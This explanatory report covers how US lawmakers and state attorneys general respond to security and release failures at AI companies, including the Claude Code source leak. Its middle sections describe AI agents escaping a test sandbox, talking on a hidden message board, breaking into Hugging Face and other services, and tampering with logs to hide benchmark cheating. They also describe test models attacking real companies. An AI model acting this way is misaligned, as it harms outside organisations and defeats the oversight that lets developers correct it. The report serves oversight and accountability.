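# How lawmakers respond to security and release failures at AI companies

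## Which failures draw a response from lawmakers

When an AI company leaks its own code or loses control of a model it is testing, members of the US Congress often respond first with an oversight letter, a request for answers or documents that is not legally binding by itself. On 2 April 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House, sent one to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, two days after source code for the company's programming tool Claude Code had leaked for the second time in just over a year. According to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026), he also asked in the letter why Anthropic had rolled back some of its internal safety rules, and pressed the company about outsiders who attack or copy its models.

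Any member can write such a letter or ask for a private briefing. Only a committee or its chair can issue a subpoena, a legally binding order to testify or produce documents, and the majority party holds the chairs. The ranking member, the most senior minority member on a committee, cannot issue one alone. Republicans held both chambers throughout 2026 and Democrats wrote most of the letters in this history, so most of the people asking could not force a reply. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) point out in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that this changes on 3 January 2027, when Democrats take over both chambers and gain subpoena power.

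### Four kinds of failure

Gottheimer's letter lumped together a leak, a repeat of that leak, a change of policy and exploitation by outsiders. These have different causes, so a question that suits one tends to get a useless answer when a lawmaker asks it about another.

An accidental disclosure happens when a company publishes material it meant to keep internal. In late March 2026, Anthropic left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft blog post about a powerful model (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The Claude Code leak followed within days. Such accidents are also release-process failures, a broader term for anything that goes wrong between building software or a model and making it available.

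A containment failure happens when a model in training or testing reaches systems that nobody authorised it to reach. OpenAI had one in July 2026, when its models got out of an isolated test and into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was running them as agents, which take actions with tools over many steps rather than only producing text.

A company can also release or run a model in a way that breaks its own rules. The large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required for particular model capabilities. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a letter of 2 September to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Casar (2026), a House Democrat from Texas, asked how OpenAI had classified the models in the July incident under its framework, and whether the required safeguards were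 in place before the test began. The letter does not establish that OpenAI broke its rules, and the incident is an imperfect example of a release failure because the main model involved was never meant for sale. It still shows why outsiders have trouble establishing this kind of failure, since they need the company's internal record of what it did as well as the published rule. A company that weakens its policy and then follows the weaker version has not broken its rules, even if lawmakers object to the change.

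The remaining kind is adversarial exploitation, where outsiders deliberately use, bypass or copy a company's model against the company's rules. It includes using the model for espionage, and distillation, which means training another model on its outputs to reproduce some of its abilities. In an unusual case in 2026, Amazon told the government that its researchers had found a possible way round the safeguards on Fable, an Anthropic model. Anthropic said this appeared to have triggered the government's restrictions on its models, but disputed how serious the finding was. According to the website of Rep. Liccardo's office, House members then demanded answers about the restrictions from the administration rather than from Anthropic.

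### Code, weights and customer data

What leaked matters, whatever the kind of failure. The source code (program text) that leaked in March ran the tool around Anthropic's model. It gave competitors a detailed view of unreleased features, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The leak mainly harms the company, through its trade secrets and copyright, and the company cannot fully reverse it. Anthropic issued over 8,000 takedown requests, according to Small's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Its Own Claude Code* (2026), but *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) describes copies on decentralised platforms that no takedown could practically reach.

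Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and the developer can't switch it off. The published accounts of the Claude Code leak list no weights. Gottheimer warned that the United States would lose its competitive edge if someone replicated Claude. That concern fits stolen weights or distillation better than it fits the leak, because a copy of Claude Code still needs a model to work.

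When a company loses customer data, its customers bear the harm and are usually the last to learn of it. Anthropic could say within hours of its leak that no sensitive customer data or credentials had got out. But when Hugging Face announced its July break-in (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026), it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer or partner data. It knew that it had lost several credentials, the passwords and keys that open other systems. Hugging Face cancelled and replaced them, but until a stolen credential is cancelled, an intruder may be able to use it to reach more systems.

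### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws. To measure the models' full capabilities, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its public products. It kept the models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. But the models could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and that service was connected to the internet.

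The problems began during training, two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent first left a note for other agents on the package service on 12 May, and an agent first used the service to get past OpenAI's boundary and reach the internet on 26 May. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart continued to leave each other messages on the service. An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May.

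OpenAI had two further warnings before anyone outside the company was harmed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using the message board, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. On 4 July the volume of agent activity took down the package service, and OpenAI opened a security incident the next day. Its security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one known route and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the message board. The company then resumed its tests.

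OpenAI explains this second decision by saying that the leaders handling the 5 July response did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. That may well be true, but one team had seen the behaviour in May and responders had traced it in June, and the information had not reached the people who needed it. This looks like a failure of management at least as much as of detection, and it is the part of the story that a lawmaker without technical staff can most easily pursue.

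By 8 July agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet. Those stuck on their tasks began looking for solutions on outside services. On 9 July one of them broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and on 10 July another found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online. In the main attack on Hugging Face, from 11 to 13 July, the agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine and, Axios reported, downloaded four private code repositories. Between 13 and 19 July agents also got into OpenAI's own research network and gained administrator access to a cluster of machines. They could read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data.

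According to OpenAI, the agents did all of this to try to cheat on a test. Before the incident, none of its models had ever correctly answered any of 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer through an easier form of cheating, but they carried on because they had read that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

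The public learned of the incident gradually. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out, but it did not know whose model the system used. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on 19 July, six days after the main attack had ended, and the company connected it to the intrusion the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, explains that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that they had already been revoked.

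On 21 July OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to its own model GPT‑5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July it added that the second model was a research prototype never intended for release, and that its models had also entered four accounts on four other services. OpenAI published the full technical report, which included the history going back to May, on 26 August. The House members who wrote to OpenAI in July were therefore asking about an event that lasted a few days, although the company's problem had begun two months earlier.

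The figures lawmakers now quote come from an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, another independent research group. METR's president, Chris Painter, presented them to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports his testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, that roughly 1,200 joined a shared board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. He also said the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, including by interfering with logs.

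These counts are probably the best available, but they cover a limited period, which Fortune (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July and Casar as 26 June to 13 July. Either way, the investigators did not examine the first weeks of the message board or the later days of the intrusion into OpenAI's own network. Casar adds that the investigators had six days of supervised access and could not rule out errors in their AI-assisted analysis.

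### Anthropic's three test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. On 23 July it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything.

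All three incidents happened in test environments belonging to Irregular, an outside firm that runs evaluations for Anthropic. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's prompt described the network as a simulation with no internet access. The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so Claude did not need to break out of the test environment to get online.

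In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address. Over four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In another exercise, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. The model used credentials from that company to get further into its systems. In the third case, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

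Anthropic considers these events closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It argues that the models acted on a false belief about where they were. House members questioned the evidence for this in their letter of 10 August to Amodei (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). The evidence seemed to rest on the models' written reasoning, and Anthropic's earlier research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour.

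In a September follow-up, Anthropic put two newer models through a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 exercise. They took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what the company called concerning rates, and in every case only after stating that the environment was a simulation. This fits Anthropic's explanation, but it also suggests that correcting the network settings would leave some of the behaviour in place, so the experiment does not settle whether the failure was operational or a failure of alignment. The distinction matters in practice to lawmakers because an operational failure leads to questions about contractors and configuration, while an alignment failure leads to questions about the model itself and everything else the company uses it for.

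### What set off the responses

Lawmakers reacted to disclosures, and the date of the failure made little difference. Anthropic's earliest test incident happened in April, but members of Congress could only write about it after 30 July. Gottheimer's letter came two days after the Claude Code leak, which anyone could see. The first letter to OpenAI covered here came ten days after the company's admission. It was a briefing request of 31 July from the Republican chairman and the Democratic ranking member of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, published by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). An incident that no company, victim or journalist reveals draws no response. At the September hearing, Senator Andy Kim said he worried that many incidents never become public. Any list of incidents and responses, including the one below, will therefore be skewed towards companies that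 look for their own failures and report them.

Congress can commission its own tests of AI products. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, covertly tested four popular chatbots at Senator Maggie Hassan's request and obtained information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. Hassan now plans hearings in the new Congress, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. OpenAI objected that the auditors had tested an older version of ChatGPT.

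Lawmakers seem to respond more strongly when a failure harms outsiders. The March leak exposed no customer data and led to a letter from one member. On 10 August, by contrast, 29 House members wrote to OpenAI about its break-in and 22 wrote to Anthropic, according to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). The OpenAI letter contained 23 questions, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026). MeriTalk reported that 19 members asked the Speaker of the House the same day to schedule hearings with both chief executives. Part of the reason may be that a human who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony, as Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) points out. Still, a handful of cases is thin evidence for any rule, and the leak was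 also a more familiar kind of failure than the break-ins, since software companies have published files by accident for decades.

The August reports led to more questions, although they should have answered many of the existing ones. Casar wrote again within a week. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, demanded answers from Sam Altman after new press reporting (Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, 2026). By the next day Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation (Solender and Curi, *Scoop*, 2026). He sent OpenAI 16 questions and objected that it had continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). Hawley chairs the subcommittee that held the 30 September hearing, where he said that Altman had declined an invitation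 to testify.

By the autumn, some lawmakers were writing to the White House about AI incidents in general. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) covers a letter in which Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, one from each party, cited several unrelated events and asked for security standards for autonomous agents.

The table shows when each incident, or a new account of it, became public. One row covers tests that the House members cited in their letter to Anthropic, which were run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Another covers a 2025 case of outside exploitation that Gottheimer raised. *Testimony of Royal Hansen* (Hansen, 2025) is a Google executive's statement at the joint hearing listed in that row.

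| Became public | Incident or new account | Response from lawmakers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | A group backed by the Chinese Communist Party exploits Claude | 17 December 2025: two House Homeland Security subcommittees hold a joint hearing | Hansen |
| 31 March 2026 | Claude Code source code leaks | 2 April: Gottheimer writes to Anthropic | Axios |
| 21 July 2026 | OpenAI says its models attacked Hugging Face | 31 July: House subcommittee leaders of both parties request a briefing | House Homeland Security Committee Democrats |
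| 28 July 2026 | OpenAI adds four accounts on other services | 10 August: 29 House members write to OpenAI | The Star |
| 30 July 2026 | Anthropic discloses three test incidents | 10 August: 22 House members write to Anthropic; 19 ask the Speaker for hearings with both companies | Office of Rep. Casar; MeriTalk |
| 4 August 2026 | UK institute reports that Mythos 5 agents targeted real people and organisations during a test | 10 August: House members raise it in the same letter to Anthropic | Office of Rep. Casar |
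| 26 August 2026 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports on the Hugging Face attack | 2 September: Casar writes again; 9 September: Blumenthal writes; by 10 September: Hawley opens an investigation; 30 September: Senate hearing | Casar; Office of Sen. Richard Blumenthal; Solender and Curi; Liu |
| Autumn 2026 | AI finds flaws in the programming language PHP; rogue AI disrupts banking services | 18 November: Cantwell and Rounds write to the White House task force on AI | *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* |
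| Late 2026 | Government auditors get attack-planning help from four chatbots | Hassan plans hearings for the new Congress | Tom's Guide |

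## Choosing between a letter, a briefing, an audit request and a subpoena

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) says that informal staff contacts and voluntary briefings make up the larger and less visible part of Congress's investigations. But the Supreme Court observed in 1927 that "mere requests for such information often are unavailing", and that volunteered information is not always accurate or complete. A lawmaker who wants answers from an AI company has to judge how much force is needed and how much their position allows them to use.

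The table runs roughly from the weakest instrument to the strongest. GAO is the Government Accountability Office.

| Instrument | Who can use it | What it compels | How fast it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's letter | Any member | Nothing | Days: Gottheimer wrote two days after the Claude Code leak | The company can ignore it |
| Group letter | Any members who agree on a text | Nothing | Weeks: 29 House members wrote to OpenAI 20 days after it admitted the attack | Time spent agreeing on the text and collecting signatures |
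| Committee leaders' briefing request | A chair, often with the ranking member | Nothing, though a subpoena may follow | Ten days after the same admission | The public may learn nothing |
| GAO audit request | Members of either party | Nothing from the company | About ten months in the chatbot case | The company may have replaced the product by then |
| Chair's investigation | A committee or subcommittee chair | Nothing until a subpoena goes out | Weeks: Hawley held a hearing about three weeks after news of his investigation | Staff time, and the chair's other priorities |
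| Subpoena backed by contempt | A committee or its chair | Testimony or documents | Weeks to the deadline, possibly more than a year in court | A political fight and a lawsuit |

A letter signed by 29 members is harder to ignore than a letter from one, but it still can't compel a response. Publishing a letter also carries a small legal risk, because a member who makes a false accusation against a company could face a defamation suit. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members from lawsuits over their legislative work, but the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that sending out information to the public is not legislative work.

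An audit request doesn't compel a company to do anything, but it also doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The GAO could test chatbots for Senator Hassan because they were on public sale, but it could not have bought access to the unreleased prototype that OpenAI was testing in July. Audits are also slow. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026, with the testing in the spring. By the time of publication, Google could reply that the auditors had used earlier models. An audit is therefore better for examining a lasting weakness in a product than a single event inside a laboratory.

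A chair's investigation usually starts with letters and interviews, which anyone could request, but the company knows that a subpoena may follow. The chair also decides what is worth investigating. In November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face attack, Jim Jordan, the Republican chair of the House Judiciary Committee, subpoenaed OpenAI's Sam Altman. According to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025), Jordan wanted information about the company's dealings with foreign governments whose content rules he thought could restrict Americans' speech. So at least one Republican chair was willing to use the strongest instrument against OpenAI, though not over safety.

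### What a committee may demand

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, so the courts infer the power to investigate from Congress's power to make laws. They require a committee that compels testimony or documents to have a legislative purpose. The leading case is *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The Senate was investigating an Attorney General who had failed to prosecute certain people after the Teapot Dome scandal, and a committee sought testimony from his brother, a private citizen. A lower court blocked this because it thought the senators wanted to put the Attorney General on trial. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the subject was one "on which legislation could be had" and that courts should presume that legislation was the Senate's real object.

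In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court said Congress's power to investigate covers existing laws and "proposed or possibly needed" ones, but that Congress may not expose private affairs for the sake of exposure. It overturned a witness's contempt conviction on due process grounds. It also listed several places where a committee can make the subject of its inquiry clear, including its authorising resolution and the chair's remarks. A vague opening statement from the chair could therefore weaken a later contempt case.

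*Trump v. Mazars* (2020) is the most recent of the three cases and probably the least important for AI companies. The Court told judges to examine subpoenas for a president's personal papers more closely by asking whether Congress needs those papers in particular, whether the demand is broader than necessary, what evidence supports its purpose, and how heavy a burden it imposes. The Congressional Research Service reads these considerations as tailored to presidents. But the Court also repeated that Congress may not use a subpoena to enforce the law or to try someone for wrongdoing, a limit that protects everyone else too.

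An inquiry into the July incident would pass this test easily. A committee that wants to know why OpenAI resumed its tests after the 5 July response can explain that it is considering a law on when companies must stop or report such tests. It doesn't need a draft bill, since the Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that a valid inquiry needs "no predictable end result". A chair who promises to prove that OpenAI committed a felony gives the company an argument to use in court. The argument would probably fail, because judges are reluctant to examine the motives of committee members, but the chair can avoid it by stating the legislative purpose in the first letter.

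Procedure has caused committees more concrete trouble. The Supreme Court has thrown out contempt convictions when a committee exceeded the jurisdiction its chamber gave it, and when a committee broke its own rules. Jurisdiction needs some care here because the July events touch on cybersecurity, commerce and criminal law, so several committees could reasonably claim a part of them.

### When a company refuses

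In the House, the chairs of the vast majority of committees can issue a subpoena alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member. In the Senate, only the chairs of the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations can do so without the ranking member's consent. On other Senate committees, a chair who cannot get that consent must win a committee vote. The Congressional Research Service's *A Survey of House and Senate Committee Rules on Subpoenas* notes that such a vote is subject to further rules on notice, agenda and quorum.

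A company generally cannot ask a court to cancel a congressional subpoena before Congress tries to enforce it. It has to refuse to comply and raise its objections during enforcement. Courts have been more open to an early challenge when a committee seeks the records from a third party, so OpenAI might be able to sue first if a committee subpoenaed its cloud provider. A corporation cannot invoke the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination, although its executives can invoke it for themselves. Objecting that the demand is too broad may not help much either. In *McPhaul v. United States* (1960) the Supreme Court accepted a demand for all of an organisation's records, correspondence and memoranda on a subject, because the inquiry itself was broad.

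Under 2 U.S.C. 192, anyone who wilfully fails to comply with a valid congressional subpoena commits a misdemeanour and risks a fine and up to a year in prison. The committee first reports the refusal to its chamber, and in practice the full House or Senate then votes on whether to send the case to a federal prosecutor. This vote can block a prosecution. In 1971 Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, refused to hand over unused footage from a documentary. The subcommittee voted unanimously to hold him in contempt and the full committee agreed by 25 votes to 13, but the House sent the case back to the committee after several members warned of the effect on the press.

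Even after a vote to hold a witness in contempt, the Justice Department claims the right to decide whether to prosecute. A conviction also punishes the witness but may not produce the documents, so contempt is most useful as a threat. During an investigation of the White House Travel Office in the 1990s, Congress received the disputed documents on the day the House was due to vote on contempt.

The alternative is a civil suit, in which a committee asks a federal court to order compliance. This is useful to a lawmaker who wants the documents more than a punishment, because a company that defies the order is in contempt of court. The Senate authorises such suits by resolution, and in the previous Congress it approved one against the chief executive of Steward Health Care, a private company. A House committee can get permission to sue from the Bipartisan Legal Advisory Group, a small group of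 House leaders.

Civil suits can be slow. The House sued to obtain testimony from Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel. A federal appeals court first ruled in 2020, and he gave his interview only after a settlement in May 2021. An AI company could not raise the same separation-of-powers arguments, so a suit against one might go faster. Each chamber can also arrest and detain a witness itself, but neither appears to have used this power since the 1930s.

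### When a false answer is a crime

Witnesses who lie under oath to a committee can face prosecution for perjury, but most statements to committees are unsworn. Lies in unsworn statements can be prosecuted under 18 U.S.C. 1001, which carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Congress amended the law in 1996 to cover false statements in any investigation or review under the authority of a "committee, subcommittee, commission or office of the Congress", so long as the inquiry follows the chamber's rules. The Congressional Research Service considers this broad enough to include interviews with committee staff.

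If a company sends a deliberately false answer to a single member who wrote on their own initiative, the case would depend on the meaning of "office". A prosecutor could argue that a member's office is an office of the Congress in ordinary English, and that nothing in the rules stops a member from making inquiries. The company could reply that the word comes at the end of a list of bodies that act for the institution, so it more naturally means something like the Office of Senate Legal Counsel. It could add that both chambers have delegated their investigative power to committees, so a member acting alone has none.

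The company's reading seems stronger, but the text does not settle the matter. A lawmaker should assume that a false reply to a personal letter is not a crime under this statute, though a company's lawyers would be unwise to rely on that. Adding signatures does not change this, and a ranking member who writes without the chair has much the same problem.

The obstruction statute, 18 U.S.C. 1505, is narrower. It protects inquiries by either House, a committee or a joint committee. It does not list a member's office, so a letter from a single member almost certainly falls outside it. The statute covers people who act with an improper purpose, including by making misleading statements or by withholding, altering or destroying documents. Congress had no inquiry into the incident when OpenAI wiped the agents' message board in July, and nothing in the company's account suggests that it intended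 to hide anything. If an employee deliberately destroyed similar evidence during a committee investigation, the statute could apply. A committee therefore has good reason to open its inquiry early and to ask the company to preserve its records before asking it to explain them.

Congress cannot prosecute these crimes, but a committee can refer a case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so a false statement made in late 2026 could still lead to a prosecution in late 2031, well into the next president's term.

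### A short request and a long one

House members made two quite different requests in response to the July incident. On 31 July, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its ranking Democrat, asked Altman for a briefing. Their two-page request, which the committee's Democrats published, set no deadline and had no numbered questions. They were concerned that the models had got past OpenAI's controls and that OpenAI had seemingly failed to detect them in real time. They added that security guardrails can stop defenders from using AI models to investigate an attack, and said they looked forward to working with industry. On 10 August, 29 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and set a deadline of 24 August.

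Ogles and Ramirez gained speed and the support of both parties, which they might have lost with a longer list of accusations. The chairman's signature also carried an implied threat of a subpoena. A briefing is especially useful soon after an incident, when outsiders do not yet know what to ask. On 31 July, for example, the public had not yet heard of the agents' message board. In a private meeting, staff can ask when the problem really began and follow up at once, and the company may speak more freely than it would in writing.

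The weakness of a briefing is that the company can choose what to tell lawmakers. The request did not commit OpenAI to a written account, or either side to publishing what it learned. It is also unclear how well the false-statements law would protect such a meeting. Ogles and Ramirez signed with their subcommittee titles, which helps, but they did not say that the subcommittee was conducting an investigation or review. Saying so would have removed much of the doubt.

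The 29 Democrats could not threaten a subpoena, so they had more to gain from asking detailed questions. Numbered questions make it easier to see which ones a company has avoided, and a deadline gives journalists a date to check for a reply. The questions also remain useful to anyone who later has the power to compel answers. However, only one party signed, and OpenAI could ignore the deadline without legal consequence. A committee chair who does not yet know the facts can reasonably start with a briefing and send written questions afterwards. A minority member may never get a briefing and is probably better off publishing the questions straight away.

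### What Alabama could order

State attorneys general can back a letter with a binding order. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) reports that on 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI over the attack. As executive officers who enforce state law, the attorneys general did not need to wait for a committee. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that 42 state attorneys general had already subpoenaed the company in June over its business practices and effects on users.

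The Alabama Attorney General's Office issued *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) on 20 August, ordering OpenAI to answer 16 requests by 10 a.m. on 14 September. Six took their wording almost directly from the 15-state letter, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. The office demanded all documents on the intrusion and the tests that led to it, and material on any other unauthorised access by an OpenAI model. OpenAI had to list any documents it withheld as legally privileged, with reasons, and say who had destroyed any documents that no longer existed, when and why.

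The order also required the person who assembled the response to swear in an affidavit that they had searched diligently, that the answers were complete and correct to the best of their knowledge, and that nobody had concealed or altered anything. A member of Congress who writes a letter can request such a statement but cannot require one.

In one troubling request, Alabama asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had ever raised a concern about the safety or security of any model test. Those employees may be the best witnesses to what managers knew, but people who expect the company to give their names to a prosecutor may keep quiet. The 15 states had asked OpenAI not to punish protected whistleblowing, but that helps only if OpenAI complies. A lawmaker making a similar request could ask for the complaints without the names and offer the employees a confidential way to come forward.

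Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* reports that the company promised to share a technical report with the relevant authorities and publish its findings. The report came out that month, but a company's report about itself cannot replace the internal documents that Alabama had demanded. On 16 September, two days after the deadline, the state's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, said in an interview that Alabama had not received everything it sought. Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*, also reports her view that attorneys general have "a lot more agile" tools than Congress.

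Robertson had an interest in saying so, since she was leading the investigation while running for attorney general as the Republican nominee. She was right that an order can be issued quickly, since Alabama's came 30 days after OpenAI's admission, but getting the documents took longer. The Next Web also points out that the subpoena states no penalty and that none of its requests mentions Alabama consumers. The latter omission gives OpenAI an obvious way to contest the subpoena's scope, because Alabama has to connect its demands to a possible breach of its own consumer-protection law. Congress, by contrast, may ask about anything that might call for new law but may not use a subpoena to enforce existing law.

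### What changes in January 2027

Minority members have few formal options when a committee chair is unwilling to act. In the House, they can call their own witnesses once the majority has scheduled a hearing, but they cannot schedule one. A federal statute, 5 U.S.C. 2954, lets seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or five members of the Senate's Homeland Security committee, request information that an executive agency "shall" provide. The statute does not cover companies, but members could use it to ask what an agency knew about an incident. Since 2023 the House has required the Oversight chair to be one of the seven, so the minority there cannot make a request without the chair. The courts have not settled whether members can enforce these requests. Individual senators have more leverage than House members because they can delay other business until they get something in return.

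From 3 January, Democratic chairs will be able to open investigations and, on most House committees, issue subpoenas alone. In the Senate, Homeland Security is the only full committee whose current rules don't require the chair to get the ranking member's consent for a subpoena. CBS News describes Hassan as its incoming chair. Democratic chairs of other Senate committees will need either the Republican ranking member's consent or a committee vote. House chairs will also want a new resolution on depositions, which are sworn private interviews, because most House committees' current authority to take them covers only the Congress that is ending.

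The 2026 letters do not become binding when the lawmakers who sent them gain power. A new chair has to send the questions again in the committee's name, state a legislative purpose, and then issue a subpoena if the answers are inadequate. A minority member who writes precise document requests now will save the committee time later.

The Justice Department will still answer to the same president, so Democratic chairs cannot count on it to prosecute a company for contempt or false statements. A civil suit may well be the more credible threat. A House committee that expects to need one should start early, because the new Congress lasts only two years.

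## Treating a failed or premature release as a governance matter

A lawmaker who writes to a company after a bad release has to decide whether to hold it responsible for an employee's mistake or for a governance failure. A governance failure is a weakness in how the company approves releases, checks them or assigns responsibility for them, and it will keep causing mistakes until someone fixes it. The Claude Code leak of 31 March 2026 is a useful case for telling the two apart because people at Anthropic gave several explanations that are not entirely consistent.

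### How the source code got out

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry of software packages, and customers install it on their own computers. Developers write programs like this in readable files, with comments and descriptive names. Before release, a build tool converts those files into a compact form that a computer can run but a person can hardly read.

A source map is a debugging file that connects the compact version of a program to its original code. Engineers use it to trace a crash to the line that caused it. A source map often contains all of the original code, so companies that want to keep their code private don't publish it. Anthropic builds Claude Code with Bun, a set of programming tools it owns. Bun produces source maps by default, according to the business magazine Success, so someone had to turn this setting off or leave the file out of the package.

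On 31 March Anthropic published version 2.1.88 with the map still inside. The file was 59.8 megabytes, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. A user named Chaofan Shou soon found it. Ghaffary and Anderson report in *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code* that a post on X that claimed to link to the code drew more than 30 million views. Within hours developers had copied the code across GitHub, a code-sharing platform.

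Reports differ on where the code was. According to IT Brew's *Anthropic code leak exposed Claude information* (2026), the map contained over 512,000 lines of it. Axios reported that the map pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, which held the full source. Lawmakers should ask which account is correct, because if Axios is right, Anthropic made two mistakes. It shipped the map and also left its source code where anyone with the address could download it.

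The roughly 1,900 leaked files made up the harness, the software around the model. According to Nolan, it instructs the model how to use other tools and provides some of the guardrails on its behaviour. The files also contained internal data on how Anthropic's models performed, and switches for dozens of features that the company had apparently built but not released. One feature would let Claude Code keep working in the background while its user was away, and another would let Claude review its last session and apply the lessons in later ones.

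Anthropic then tried to have the copies removed, but it removed too many. By the next morning it had used a copyright request to take more than 8,000 copies and adaptations off GitHub, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic Races to Contain Leak of Code Behind Claude AI Agent*. The number is so large because GitHub may apply one request to a project's whole network of copies when developers are still copying it. GitHub did this with an Anthropic request in March 2025, when the network had 15 members (GitHub, 2025). In 2026 the network had about 8,100. Anthropic later withdrew most of the request and limited it to one project and 96 copies.

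The takedowns did not contain the leak. Developers had already rewritten and adapted the program, which kept its design effectively public, according to IANS's *Anthropic’s Claude Code Leak Exposes Safety Gaps, Offers a Playbook for Rivals* (2026). The checks that matter therefore come before publication.

### Two earlier exposures

Anthropic had already exposed Claude Code's source once, in February 2025, when it released an early version of the tool. People could see how the tool worked and how it connected to Anthropic's internal systems. The company withdrew the software and removed the public code. Nolan describes that leak as similar to the one in 2026. If the cause was the same, Anthropic had 13 months to add a check that would have prevented the second leak.

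The other exposure came to light five days before the 2026 leak. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model*, reports that it involved the content management system Anthropic used to prepare and publish pages on its website. Files uploaded to the system were public unless staff marked them private, and anyone who knew how to request a file could retrieve it without logging in. Staff had apparently forgotten to restrict some files.

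Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the nearly 3,000 exposed files. Many were unused banners and logos. The files also included the draft post announcing Mythos, details of a private retreat for European chief executives, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. Anthropic closed off access after Fortune, which broke the story, told it about the problem.

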